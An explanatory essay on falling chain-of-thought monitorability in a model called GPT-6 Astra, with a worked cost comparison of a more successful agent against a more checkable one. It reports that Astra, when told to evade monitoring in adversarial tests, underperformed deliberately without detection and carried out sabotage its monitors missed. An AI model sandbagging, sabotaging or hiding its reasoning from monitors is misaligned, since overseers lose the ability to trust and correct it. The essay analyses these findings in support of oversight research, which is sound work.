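In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which was optimistic because models that can't control their reasoning text can't easily tidy it up for a monitor. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model at the time, reported that monitorability had fallen compared with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack quotes the more detailed model card as describing "a substantial decrease", which held across most output lengths.

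When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that the internal monitors missed. OpenAI stresses that these were adversarial tests and that it found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text. It also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, with roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

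Fewer flags could mean that the agent behaved better. If the flags were based partly on the chain of thought, they could also mean that the reasoning contained less for the monitor to flag. The two findings are compatible, but the second makes the first harder to confirm.

Astra is more capable than Sol and less monitorable, but the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't show how much monitorability reduces performance. To measure that, OpenAI would have to build the best version of Astra it could with Sol's monitorability, using the same amount of computation, and see how much worse it performed than the actual Astra.

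Architecture could sharpen the trade-off. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before writing a word. Several safety experts were alarmed less by Astra itself than by the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. A standard would help because a developer that accepts worse performance on its own may lose customers to one that doesn't.

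The decline may extend beyond one company. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Success rates don't measure some drawbacks of oversight. OpenAI says that monitoring Astra's tool use takes significant computation, and that the company's safety requirements as a whole slow the release of new models.

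### When a less successful agent is worth more

A performance cost is worth paying if the explanations prevent enough harm. Suppose a company can choose between two agents and gives each of them 100 tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successes | 80 | 74 |
| Failures | 20 | 26 |
| Share of failures that reviewers catch | 30% | 60% |
| Failures caught | 6 | 15.6 |
| Failures not caught | 14 | 10.4 |

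Agent B fails more often, but its explanations are easier to check, so fewer of its failures get past the reviewers. Count each success as worth 1 and each uncaught failure as costing c. Assume that a caught failure is worth zero, that review is free and that reviewers raise no false alarms. Agent A is then worth 80 − 14c and agent B is worth 74 − 10.4c. B is better when

74 − 10.4c > 80 − 14c, so 3.6c > 6, so c > 1.67 (approximately)

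If a completed refund request saves the shop $5 of staff time, B is the better choice once an uncaught mistake costs more than about $8.33. Wrongly paying a $40 refund costs well above that. A is the better choice for an agent that suggests titles for internal documents, because a bad title costs almost nothing.

The threshold depends on the assumptions. Suppose reviewers need longer to read B's explanations, and the extra time is equivalent to losing 0.02 of a success per task. B then loses 2 points over the 100 tasks, and the threshold rises to 8/3.6, or about 2.2. If reviewers also wrongly stopped 5% of B's successes, B would lose another 3.7 points and the threshold would be about 3.3. But a caught failure may be worth something, because a person can take over the task. Counting each one as half a success, and again ignoring review time and false alarms, adds 3 points for A and 7.8 for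 B, which lowers the threshold to about 0.33.

The 60% catch rate matters most. If reviewers caught less than about 46% of B's failures, more failures would get through with B than with A, and B would be worse whatever a missed failure costs. Human auditors did badly at finding sabotage in long traces, so a company can't assume that more explanation will raise the catch rate. Extra text can even lower it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a UK test in which an AI monitor missed 19% of violations when it read only the actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. Before the company accepts six fewer successes in every hundred, it should therefore plant known failures in both agents' work and measure how many its own reviewers catch.
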